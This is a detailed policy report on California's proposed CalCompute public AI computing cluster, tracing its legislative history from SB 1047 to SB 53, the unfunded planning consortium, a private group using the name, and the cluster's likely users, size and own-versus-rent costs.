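# CalCompute: California's plan for a public AI computing cluster

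## What CalCompute is and how the proposal changed from SB 1047 to SB 53

CalCompute is a proposed public computing cluster that would give researchers, start-ups and others in California access to the hardware needed for artificial intelligence (AI) work. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, included the idea in Senate Bill (SB) 1047 in February 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024 and signed a successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. SB 53 requires only a plan for the cluster, and only if the Legislature sets aside money for the planning.

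### Compute, clusters and the word "public"

"Compute" means the processing power used to train, run or study AI models. Most of it comes from GPUs, chips first designed for computer graphics that perform many simple calculations at once. To train a model, a computer repeatedly adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve the model's outputs. Training a large model on one chip would take far too long, so developers divide the work among many chips, which exchange partial results. A slow connection between them would leave expensive chips idle, so a cluster links its chips with a fast network. The cluster can work on one large job or serve hundreds of people with small ones.

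Much AI research is experimental. Finding out why a model gives false answers, or whether a safety measure survives further training, requires running the model many times and often retraining versions of it. This takes GPUs even when the research has no commercial purpose, and companies have far more GPUs than universities do. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, quotes a Washington Post report that Meta was aiming for 350,000 GPUs while Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68.

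The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), includes a definition of a computing cluster that gives a sense of scale at the top of the industry. It covers machines on a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. The same bill would have regulated models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A cluster that just met the definition could perform that many operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, at peak speed, though real jobs run slower. Legislators wrote the definition to decide which cluster operators had to check up on their customers. Neither the definition nor the CalCompute section in any version of SB 1047 or SB 53 set a size for CalCompute.

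In CalCompute's case, "public" refers to who owns the machines, who pays for them and who decides how they are used. This differs from the industry term "public cloud", which means commercial services, such as Amazon's, that rent machines to any paying customer. Every version of the text called for "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform". Legislators never defined the phrase, but on an ordinary reading it rules out a scheme in which the state merely buys time from a commercial provider and hands it out. The money would come from the state budget, with private donations allowed. The operators would choose users and projects through a set process, whereas a commercial provider allocates access mostly by price. The drafts left the design of that process to the planners.

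### The two bills

SB 1047 was chiefly a safety bill. Its main duties fell on developers of models that crossed the 10^26 threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. They would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and comparable disasters. CalCompute took up one short section near the end. According to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy, the Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day.

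Wiener brought CalCompute back in early 2025 in a much narrower bill. That version, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), contained little beyond the cluster and protection for employees who report dangers at AI companies. The CalCompute section kept its number from SB 1047. Later that year, legislators added disclosure requirements. The signed law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and developers of the most advanced models to report serious safety incidents to the state.

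### From an order to build to an order to plan

The first draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), directed the state's Department of Technology to commission consultants from national laboratories, public universities, professional associations and the private sector "to create a public cloud computing cluster". The order was weaker than it sounds, because it set no completion date, required only a yearly progress report to the Legislature, and it too depended on a future appropriation. Much of the consultants' listed work was also planning: surveying existing cloud providers, estimating costs, and devising a way to pick projects.

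On 18 June 2024 the bill came before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), lists several changes that Wiener had agreed to work on, including placing CalCompute in California's university system instead of the Department of Technology. The analysis covers this change in a single line and gives no reason for it. The bill text before the California Legislature on 3 July still required the department to commission consultants and create the cluster.

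By the end of August, the bill no longer ordered CalCompute to be built. The enrolled bill, the final text that both houses sent to the governor, instead required a consortium within the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), the department's parent agency, to "develop a framework for the creation of" CalCompute. This change most likely came with the amendments of 19 or 22 August, the two that FastDemocracy lists for the last weeks before passage. The bill also softened Wiener's commitment on the host, requiring the consortium to make "reasonable efforts" to have CalCompute established within the University of California "to the extent possible".

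SB 53 repeats this section nearly word for word. The deadline is a year later, and each eligible group now gets a fixed number of seats on the consortium. The enrolled SB 1047 had only listed the groups eligible for seats.

| | SB 1047 as introduced, February 2024 | SB 1047 as enrolled, August 2024 | SB 53 as signed, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Create the cluster | Write a framework for creating it | Write a framework for creating it |
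| **Purposes** | Research into safe deployment of large models; equitable innovation | Safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable AI, through research that benefits the public and wider access to compute | As in the enrolled SB 1047 |
| **Host** | None named; Department of Technology in charge | University of California, if possible | University of California, if possible |
| **Planner** | Consultants whom the department commissions | 14-member consortium within GovOps | 14-member consortium within GovOps |
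| **Deadline** | None; yearly progress reports | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

### What happened to safety research

The August rewrite also changed the cluster's purpose. Until then, the bill had given the cluster a "primary focus" with two parts: studying the "safe and secure deployment" of large AI models, and making innovation more equitable. The rewrite dropped the focus on deployment research. The framework must now describe a cluster that advances AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" by, at minimum, "fostering research and innovation that benefits the public" and widening access to compute.

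Safety is now one of four adjectives describing the AI that CalCompute's operators should help bring about. The newer wording also says that more people should have access, but it no longer specifies what kind of work should come first, as the older wording did. A team forecasting wildfires and a team testing whether a model will deceive its overseers therefore have equal priority. The consortium has to propose how to select users and projects, so it could still recommend putting safety research first, but the first draft would have written that priority into law.

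The later texts drop two of the consultants' smaller tasks instead of passing them to the consortium. The consultants would have examined how California's computing resources could help in a security, health or natural-disaster emergency, and designed a way to judge the harm that projects might do downstream. The later texts also add requirements that the first draft lacked, including a recommended governance structure, an analysis of what the cluster would cost the state, and seats for labour organisations. SB 1047 had opened with a finding that the state should help make compute accessible to academic researchers and start-ups as well as large companies. None of the sixteen findings at the start of SB 53 concerns access to compute.

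Senator Scott Wiener's descriptions of CalCompute did not track the changes in the drafts. When he introduced SB 1047, whose text then put safety research first, he presented CalCompute as a way for "startups, researchers, and community groups" to take part in building large AI systems, which would help align those systems with the values and needs of Californian communities. After the veto, a press release from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, mentioned low-cost compute for researchers and start-ups. In April 2025, eight months after the safety focus was removed from the text, he told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the cluster "will conduct research into the safe and secure deployment" of large models, according to the committee's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). This repeated the language of the 2024 draft. He may have meant it as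 a statement of intent, or his staff may have reused an old paragraph, but it implies a dedicated safety-research facility that the law doesn't promise.

### Why the sponsors joined a cluster to a safety bill

In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that propose and campaign for it. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth-led group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, part of a national organisation that works on economic inequality and corporate power. Of the three, Economic Security California Action cared most about the cluster. The letters from the other two that Senate analysts quoted in 2024 discuss testing, cybersecurity and the dangers of advanced models, but not CalCompute.

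In Economic Security California's *Landmark CA legislation would create 'public cloud' allowing equitable AI access* (2024), the group's director, Teri Olle, said that a handful of companies dominate AI and that the cost of compute shuts out people who may have good ideas in science or medicine but cannot pay to pursue them. Safety rules restrain the dominant companies but do not create AI developed for purposes other than profit, and Olle argued that a public cloud would make room for it. She also called such technology "a safeguard" against the business practices by which corporations have amassed power. On this view, the rules and the cluster both address the problem of a few private firms deciding how AI develops.

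In the spring and summer of 2024, SB 1047 also included a pricing rule with the same aim. It would have required cloud companies and developers of the largest models to publish uniform prices and refrain from unlawful discrimination among customers. Economic Security California Action defended the rule in its letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, arguing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control access to both computing power and large models, and also own businesses that compete with their customers. SB 53 has no pricing rule, so CalCompute is the only part of the law aimed directly at concentration in the market for compute.

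On the day of signing, the group's parent body, Economic Security Project, said in *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025) that the law "creates CalCompute", which will provide a public option and "dilute this concentrated market". The law itself sets up a consortium to plan the cluster, and whether the cluster could dilute the market depends on its size, which nobody has fixed. The California Governor's Office (2025) confused the consortium with the cluster by calling the consortium CalCompute. It also listed the provision under "Innovation" rather than "Safety", which suggests that the governor's staff saw the cluster more as a benefit for the AI economy than as a safety measure.

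### The veto and the opposition

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, did not mention CalCompute. He summarised the bill as a set of duties on developers and their suppliers of computing power, plus a new state board, and he objected to the duties. He wrote that a threshold based on a model's cost and size could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for applying strict standards whether or not a system was used in a high-risk setting. California governors can strike single items from spending measures but must accept or reject other bills whole, so Newsom could not veto the duties and keep CalCompute. Its absence from the message is weak evidence that he approved of it. He signed SB 53 a year later with almost the same CalCompute section, which is better evidence that the cluster was not the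 reason for the veto.

Industry opponents even praised CalCompute. In *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE*, O'Boyle (2024) wrote that Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, commended its inclusion but thought the bill's "problematic aspects" outweighed the benefits. On 28 August, after the order to build the cluster had become an order to plan it, eight organisations, including Chamber of Progress, used the change as an argument for a veto (Chamber of Progress, *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, 2024). In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), they complained that the cluster had been "reduced to a mere feasibility study" and might never be built. Their description of the change was fair, but praise is easy to offer in a letter meant to defeat the bill, and it doesn't show that the signatories would have lobbied for the money.

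The first draft of SB 1047 let the Department of Technology accept private donations for CalCompute. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, warned that these would probably come from the companies the bill set out to regulate and could give them influence over the project and over later regulation. It asked for limits on donors and for priority to public funds. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysts shared the concern and suggested that Wiener add safeguards against "cooption by the larger industry". The enrolled bill, and later SB 53, instead let the University of California accept donations if it became the host. The section sets no limits on who may give, but the consortium must describe in detail any partnership or contract it proposes with a company.

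The opposition to SB 53 suggests that opponents objected to its disclosure duties rather than to CalCompute. In April 2025, when the bill consisted of CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, the Senate Judiciary Committee listed no opposition, and an earlier committee had approved it by 13 votes to 0. After legislators added the disclosure duties, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded two groups against the bill and three more, including the California Chamber of Commerce, that would oppose it unless it was amended. Trade groups often wait to oppose a bill until it nears passage, so the timing isn't conclusive. But the two outright opponents, Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, had both signed the 2024 letter in which they regretted that CalCompute had been reduced to a study.

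## What the law requires before anything can be built, and where it stands

SB 53 placed the CalCompute provisions in section 11546.8 of California's Government Code. Under these provisions, the Legislature first appropriates money, and three authorities then appoint a consortium to write a plan. GovOps sends the plan to the Legislature by 1 January 2027, and the consortium then dissolves. In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, this process did not appear to have started.

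### The appropriation

Under subdivision (k), the CalCompute section of SB 53 takes effect "only upon an appropriation in a budget act, or other measure" for the section's purposes. An appropriation is a legislative act that sets aside public money for a stated purpose. SB 53 does not contain one, and the California Legislature's summary of the bill lists "Appropriation: NO".

The section has therefore been enacted but is not in effect. Although a consortium is "hereby established" in the section's opening words, it does not exist, and GovOps has no duty to form it, until funding is provided. The rest of SB 53 does not depend on that funding, and its disclosure rules for AI developers took effect in 2026.

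Legislators could provide the money in the annual budget, a bill amending it during the year, or a separate bill. Subdivision (k) sets no minimum amount, but the money has to be for CalCompute, so GovOps probably couldn't start the process by drawing on its ordinary budget. A donor couldn't start it either, because the clause on private donations applies only once the University of California is the host.

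GovOps estimated that planning would cost $2.5 million for expert contractors, infrastructure planning and staff, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The money would come from the General Fund, California's main pot of tax revenue. GovOps could not break the figure down, and the committee's analysts gave their own range, from the high hundreds of thousands of dollars to the low millions. GovOps expected to rely on contract workers because the bill left so little time, so a longer schedule might change the cost. The estimate also left out members' expenses, which the analysts thought might reach the low tens of thousands of dollars. The Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026) gives total state spending as $351.7 billion, of which $2.5 million would be about seven dollars in every million.

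### The consortium

The GovOps secretary would choose eight of the 14 members, four from universities and national laboratories and four who are experts in technology and AI. The Speaker of the Assembly would choose three members from labour organisations whose workers AI affects. The Senate Rules Committee would choose the remaining three from groups with relevant expertise, such as ethicists and consumer advocates.

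The secretary serves in the governor's administration, so the governor's side would pick a majority of the consortium's members. The section has no rules on voting, a quorum or a chair, so it is unclear how much that majority would matter. It also sets no deadline for the appointments. Start-ups and cloud companies get no reserved seats, though the secretary could choose technical experts who work for them. Members would receive expenses but no pay, which favours people whose employers will let them do the work on company or university time.

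### The framework report

The consortium's only product would be a framework report, with seven required elements:

1. a survey of the public, private and non-profit cloud computing infrastructure that California already has;
2. an analysis of what it would cost the state to build and maintain CalCompute, with recommended sources of funding;
3. recommendations on governance and on running the cluster from day to day;
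4. recommended terms of use, including a process for choosing users and projects;
5. an analysis of the state's technology workforce and of fair ways to strengthen it, including CalCompute's role;
6. a detailed description of any proposed partnership, contract or licence with a company or other non-governmental body;
7. recommendations on how to give priority to current public employees in creating and managing the cluster.

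Two of the seven elements concern workers, which is consistent with labour having three seats. None requires the consortium to consider whether the state should build the cluster at all. The consortium must estimate the cost of a publicly owned cluster, but it does not have to compare this with the cost of renting the same capacity from a commercial provider. A legislator deciding whether to fund the cluster would probably want that comparison first, and the consortium is free to add it.

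The section also requires CalCompute to include a "fully owned and hosted" platform, staff to operate and maintain it, and staff to support and train its users. It doesn't name the platform's owner, so the state, the university or a new public body might all qualify. It is also unclear whether publicly owned machines in a rented data centre would count as "hosted". The section sets no staffing levels, so a two-person help desk and a department of research engineers could both count as "necessary human expertise", though the difference would matter a great deal to a biologist who has never trained a model.

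The consortium only has to try to place CalCompute within the University of California, probably because the state constitution gives the university's Regents control over most of its affairs and leaves the Legislature little power to order it to take on a project. The university would also have a financial reason to hesitate, because operating the cluster could put it under cost pressure of an "unknown but potentially significant amount", according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations. If the university declined, the consortium could recommend another host, but the donation clause would not apply there.

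The consortium could still propose to bring in companies, for instance to supply or install the machines. Its report would then have to show that each deal met the requirements on ownership, staffing and efforts to place the cluster in the university.

### From a report to a cluster

The consortium would dissolve once GovOps submitted the report, and the section requires no further action. The Legislature would not have to vote on the plan or hold a hearing. A working cluster would still need a second, much larger appropriation from the Legislature, a willing host, and someone to buy the machines and hire the staff. By then, the people who wrote the plan would have no official role in defending or revising it.

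Economic Security Project therefore overstates the law when it says SB 53 "creates" CalCompute. Legislative staff used similar wording in a late committee analysis, the California State Assembly's *SB 53*, which describes the consortium's job as "to create a public computing cluster". The UC CalCompute Coalition, a private group that campaigns for the cluster, lists only three things that must happen "before CalCompute can be built": the appropriation, the appointments and the report. It leaves out the decision to build and the money to do it.

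### Has anyone paid for the plan?

Newsom signed a main bill of the California Legislature's *Budget Act of 2025* (2025) on 27 June 2025, three months before he signed SB 53, so the 2025–26 budget was too early to be a response to that law. In August 2025, the Assembly's fiscal analysts still described the CalCompute provisions as waiting for an appropriation.

The most direct evidence for 2026–27 is a StateScoop news article, *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (1 December 2026), which reports that the May review of the state budget omitted CalCompute. The article does not make clear whether the governor withdrew money he had proposed earlier or never proposed any.

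The budget documents are consistent with this account but don't prove it. The overview in the Assembly Budget Committee's report on the final deal does not mention CalCompute, but $2.5 million might be too small to be listed there. The summary of the enacted budget, in the State of California's *General Government and Statewide Issues* (2026), lists much smaller sums, including $400,000 a year for the governor's business office to work with AI and other emerging industries, partly by connecting companies with research universities and national laboratories. That office's list has nothing for CalCompute. GovOps did seek money for another programme, the California Education Learning Lab. The agenda of the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026) for 23 April includes that request, for $4 million a year.

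StateScoop reported in December that a private group was standing in for the official consortium, which it would have had little reason to do if the Legislature had funded the consortium. An appropriation could still be in a single GovOps line of the budget act, or in AB 113, a later bill to amend the California Legislature's *Budget Act of 2026* (2026).

There is no sign that the later steps have happened either. In May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition stated on its website that the official consortium had no members yet and could have none without an appropriation. In August *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in the State of California's online register of required reports, showed the due date but no filed report. The deadline is unlikely to have been extended, since the California Legislature's codified text still had the original deadline and appropriation condition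 in May, and StateScoop's December article also gives the date as 1 January.

### The private group with the same name

StateScoop's article does not clearly distinguish a private group from the body described in SB 53. It names Daniel Romo as director of the "2026 CalCompute Consortium". Romo told the outlet that his independent group had been working with GovOps and decided to form a consortium itself after the budget omitted the initiative. He said GovOps gave the group its "blessing".

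GovOps could not have turned the group into the statutory consortium, regardless of what it told the group. The section was not in force, and even if it had been, the GovOps secretary could have appointed only eight of the 14 members. The Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee appoint the other six.

The UC CalCompute Coalition, a non-profit called CalCompute and Romo's consortium appear to be the same group. The coalition describes itself on its campaign website as "an independent, community-led effort", so the "UC" in its name does not mean it is part of the university. The non-profit, which sought donations on the funding platform Manifund, directs readers to the same website to meet its team, and StateScoop links there when it mentions Romo's consortium.

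The non-profit states on Manifund that it is not a government agency. It also writes that "our report is due to the California legislature" and that it has "the mandate" to change the field, but SB 53 gives it neither a deadline nor a mandate. It asked for about $13,700, of which $3,700 was for large language models to help with research and writing, and $10,000 was to rent compute for testing AI models and for researchers who lack access. The total is about 0.5 per cent of GovOps' planning estimate, but the two figures are hard to compare because the non-profit asked for tools and not for salaries.

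The group has organised its work around the seven elements in the statute, and the UC CalCompute Coalition's *Coalition Research* page covers all seven. The group scheduled the survey of existing infrastructure and the cost analysis for September 2026, governance and terms of use for October, and the workforce and partnerships for December. It planned to deliver the whole report to the Legislature on 1 January. According to StateScoop, the participants include researchers from seven California universities and people from Empire AI, New York's public AI computing initiative. Romo also wants the survey to become a permanent map of who has computing capacity, who needs it and how they could share it.

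Some of the non-profit's work could be useful to the state. Surveying campuses for spare GPUs does not require a statute, and an official consortium could later take over the survey to save work. The cost analysis calls for more caution, because the non-profit exists partly to advocate for public compute and counts "generating momentum" in the Legislature to fund and build the cluster as one measure of its success. The non-profit may send legislators its own report, but that would not satisfy section 11546.8, which requires a report from the 14-member consortium, submitted by GovOps.

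### If 1 January passes

If the date passes without an appropriation, GovOps will not have broken the law, because its duty to submit a report will not have taken effect. The section has no expiry date, so it would stay in the code, and a later appropriation would bring it into force with a deadline already past.

Legislators could avoid this by changing the date in the bill that supplied the money. They already moved it back a year between SB 1047 and SB 53. If they left it unchanged, the consortium could probably still do its work. The section dissolves the consortium when GovOps submits the report, whatever the date, and sets no penalty for lateness. California courts usually treat such deadlines as instructions to act promptly that don't remove a public body's power to act late.

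The next regular chance for funding is the 2027–28 budget. Newsom's successor will present its May revision and choose the GovOps secretary, who would appoint most of the consortium.

GovOps has endorsed the cluster. In September 2026 Newsom ordered the agency to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, on matters such as audits inside AI laboratories and a "kill switch" for advanced models. His order, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), did not mention CalCompute. But according to StateScoop, the agency's report of 16 November calls for a publicly owned cluster on which independent researchers could test advanced AI systems and safety measures. That purpose is close to the one in the first draft of SB 1047. Under the proposal, the state would fund the cluster through a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to independent verification organisations, which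 are outside bodies that assess AI models for safety. Romo supports the recommendation but called safety oversight "such a small aspect" of what his group has in mind.

The GovOps report is not the framework report and does not appropriate money, and the governor has given its CalCompute proposal little prominence. The press release that announced the report, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), has three proposals at the top, on safety standards and testing, emergency shutdowns, and limits on AI that designs its own successors. The surcharge would also take time to raise money, because Newsom's order gives GovOps until 1 May 2027 just to publish the rules for verification organisations to apply for state approval.

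## Whom the cluster would serve, how large it should be and who would pay

SB 53 leaves the consortium to propose who may use CalCompute, and the cluster's size and cost depend on who those users are. Two hundred graduate students who each need four GPUs for a week could take turns on a cluster far too small for one team to train a large model from scratch.

### Who is short of compute

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers, most of them PhD students, at 35 institutions around the world about their hardware in April 2024. The typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, for days rather than weeks. Of all respondents, 85 per cent had no budget for renting cloud compute, 66 per cent rated their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower, and 41 per cent could not spread one job over several machines. The sample was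 small, and respondents heard about the survey by word of mouth, on Twitter or on Slack. People who were dissatisfied with their GPUs were probably more likely to answer.

At a National Science Foundation workshop summarised in *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), researchers described testing ideas on a single GPU and then queuing for a few shared machines. One said that jobs needing several GPUs sometimes never ran. Experts quoted in *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) said that teachers have even less access, because researchers use most of the time on campus clusters. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that academic labs' share of the most compute-heavy models fell from about 65 per cent in the early 2010s to about 10 per cent in the early 2020s, as companies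 pulled ahead.

The main contrary evidence comes from a larger survey. Micah Musser and colleagues published its first results in 2023 for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and concluded that compute was not the main constraint on most AI researchers. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same survey in more detail, using 410 complete responses, two-thirds of them from academics. Ninety per cent of respondents called talent very or extremely important to their most significant project, and 52 per cent said the same of large amounts of compute. About half said they would hire people first if their budget doubled, and about a fifth said they would buy compute first. Academics were no more worried about future access to compute than researchers in industry were.

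Both findings can be true, because a researcher may be unhappy with four GPUs and still want a good engineer more than extra GPUs. Researchers also choose projects to fit their hardware, as one of the CSET respondents said of their own work, so a survey about past projects misses those that nobody attempted. Three-quarters of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project for lack of compute. The timing also matters, because most of the answers date from June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT drew much of the field towards large language models.

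The heaviest users of compute in the CSET survey were also the most eager for more, and Gelles and colleagues warn that a general offer of compute could widen the gap between them and everyone else. Use of national research computers is already uneven. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, report that the most research-intensive universities accounted for about 71 per cent of users and three-quarters of computing time from 2014 to 2023. In California, an open competition for time would probably favour University of California campuses over the California State University, where faculty spend more of their time teaching.

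More respondents to the CSET survey wanted government grants (325) than government compute (268). Recipients can use a grant to buy GPUs or hire someone, but they pay market prices for the GPUs, which is a poor bargain if a shared cluster can supply them for less.

The evidence on start-ups is much thinner, since only 17 of the CSET respondents worked at companies with fewer than 50 people. A start-up with investors can usually rent GPUs, so the case for serving it depends on price and availability. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes on-demand capacity in early 2026 as sold out across all types of GPU. A public agency that uses a trained model to answer residents' questions needs a few GPUs at all hours and strict protection for personal data, whereas research clusters usually run jobs from a queue. Serving both agencies and researchers would in practice mean operating two systems.

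### Which safety research needs a large cluster

Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described CalCompute's purpose as supporting "AI research and safety testing". Much of that testing needs little hardware. The experiments in *ThinkSafe* (2026), on safety training for reasoning models, ran on two H100s, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia launched in 2022. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports using about 153 GPU-hours on eight older A100s, or about 19 hours with all eight running at once. Researchers can also study a small model's internal workings, or try to trick it into misbehaving, on hardware that many universities already have.

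Researchers need a large cluster to study how training produces a behaviour. To find out whether removing dangerous material from the training data makes a model safer, they have to train it from scratch at least twice, with and without the material, then repeat the comparison at larger sizes to see whether the result holds. Khandelwal and colleagues give an example from computer vision of what happens when few people can afford such comparisons. Researchers attributed the success of CLIP, a model that links images with text, mainly to its training objective, and it took three years for controlled experiments to show that the objective mattered less than they had thought.

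The largest open models, whose weights anyone can download, also need more than one machine. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up 1,000 gigabytes, while a machine with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, takes several times more memory if it changes every weight.

Some safety research would not be possible on a public cluster of any size, because outside researchers cannot inspect the weights of a company's closed model unless the company lets them. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore recommend arranged access to companies' systems and outside audits in addition to public compute. GovOps' proposed test cluster would need an arrangement of this kind for closed models.

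*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points out that safety research within AI companies competes for chips with work on new capabilities and with paying customers. Reserving part of CalCompute for safety would avoid that competition. But the same paper notes that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research and can itself advance capabilities, so a quota would need reviewers who could judge the difference. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest favouring work that companies have little reason to do, a broader test that might be easier to apply. Safety, interpretability, and models for neglected diseases or under-resourced languages would all qualify.

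### How large

How long a cluster needs to train a model follows from a simple formula:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of GPUs × peak speed × efficiency)

A cluster of 1,000 GPUs, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second (roughly that of an H100), would perform 4 × 10^17 operations a second if jobs reached 40 per cent of that peak. That is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations a year. Training a model at SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, above which the law's duties on developers begin, would occupy the whole cluster for about eight years.

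Ten thousand such GPUs would do it in nine and a half months. That is a realistic size for a public system, since Khandelwal and colleagues confirmed that a Swiss initiative planned 10,000 H100s for the country's universities. However, Allen and Taufer write that the training compute of notable models has been doubling about every five months, which is more than fivefold in a year, so a public cluster that matched those of the leading companies when it opened would soon fall behind.

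A cluster of 1,000 GPUs could still train models well beyond what the researchers in the 2024 survey could train, though far behind today's leading models. Using the whole cluster, training a model with 7 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, would take about two and a half days. A model with 70 billion weights would take about 24 days on the same amount of data. These estimates use a common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per weight for each token. The two models match the smallest and largest versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, in size and amount of training data.

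The same cluster could give 250 groups four H100s each. Khandelwal and colleagues found that four H100s can train a research model with a billion weights from scratch in eight days. Fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights on 100 million tokens would take four GPUs about 45 minutes at 40 per cent efficiency. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* reports using 153 GPU-hours. The whole cluster could run tens of thousands of projects that size in a year, even if the published total leaves out some failed runs. Small safety experiments are a good reason to have a shared cluster, but they do little to justify a large one. The case for thousands of GPUs depends on people who want to train models from scratch or work on the biggest open ones.

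The 40 per cent figure is an assumption, and an inexperienced user would probably achieve less. When Khandelwal and colleagues trained models with default settings, training took about six times as long as the chips' peak speed implied, an efficiency of about 17 per cent. At that rate, the 24-day job would take nearly two months. With better settings, training ran on average 4.3 times faster on the same hardware. A few engineers helping users choose settings could therefore add as much useful capacity as a large purchase of chips.

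### Own or rent

SB 53 calls for a "fully owned" platform. Whether that saves money depends chiefly on utilisation, the share of available GPU-hours that users take up. An owned GPU costs nearly as much idle as busy, while a customer who rents by the hour pays only for the hours used. Owning becomes cheaper above this point:

break-even utilisation = (purchase cost ÷ years of life + yearly running cost) ÷ (GPUs × 8,760 hours × rental price)

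If 1,000 GPUs cost $40 million, last five years and cost $4 million a year to run, owning them would cost $12 million a year. Renting the same number all year at $2 per GPU per hour would cost $17.5 million, so owning is cheaper if users take up more than about 68 per cent of the hours.

Rental prices were higher than $2 in late 2026. For mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives an index of completed rentals from specialist GPU cloud companies and a median of advertised prices. Amazon charged more for blocks of time paid for in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), a page last updated in October 2026. With the other assumptions unchanged, the break-even point falls:

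| H100 rental price per hour | Basis | Break-even utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | Assumption | 68% |
| $2.74 | Completed rentals, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | 50% |
| $3.53 | Median advertised price, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | 39% |
| $5.97 | Amazon, prepaid blocks, October 2026 (IntuitionLabs) | 23% |

The costs of owning are less certain. GMI Cloud's *2026 Cost of Renting or Buying NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Data Centers* (2026) puts an eight-GPU server at $200,000 to $320,000, or $25 million to $40 million for 1,000 GPUs. GMI Cloud rents out GPUs, so it has a reason to make buying look expensive, but its figure leaves out the network between servers, storage and the building. The $4 million for annual running costs is also an assumption. If each GPU and its share of the cooling drew 1.5 kilowatts, electricity alone would cost $2.6 million a year at 20 cents a kilowatt-hour. If the purchase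 cost $50 million and annual running costs were $8 million, break-even utilisation at a rental price of $2.74 per GPU-hour would rise from 50 per cent to 75 per cent. The comparison excludes staff who help users, because the state would need them whether it bought or rented.

A large customer would more likely sign a contract than rent by the hour, and would then also pay for idle time. SemiAnalysis reports that the price of one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. At those prices, renting 1,000 GPUs costs $14.9 million and $20.6 million a year, compared with $12 million to own them under the original assumptions. Renting also carries the risk of price increases. A programme with a fixed budget that went from the October price to the March price on renewal would have had to cut its capacity by more than a quarter.

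Academic demand is uneven, however. Respondents in the 2024 survey and participants at the NSF workshop described shortages before conference deadlines. If the state bought enough GPUs for those weeks, many would sit idle at other times. It could instead own enough for ordinary demand and rent more at the peaks. SB 53 seems to allow this, because it requires CalCompute to include an owned platform but does not limit it to that platform.

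### Does the hardware age too fast?

Five respondents to the CSET survey doubted that government compute would stay accessible, supported and up to date. State procurement is slow, and for CalCompute it could begin only after a plan, a second appropriation and an agreement with a host. Delivery adds another six to twelve months, according to GMI Cloud. Falling rental prices have at times supported these doubts. In SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the index price of renting an H100 fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in November 2025. If rents started at $2.74 and fell by 20 per cent a year, a purchased cluster would need 74 per cent utilisation over five years to break even with renting, compared with 50 per cent if rents stayed constant.

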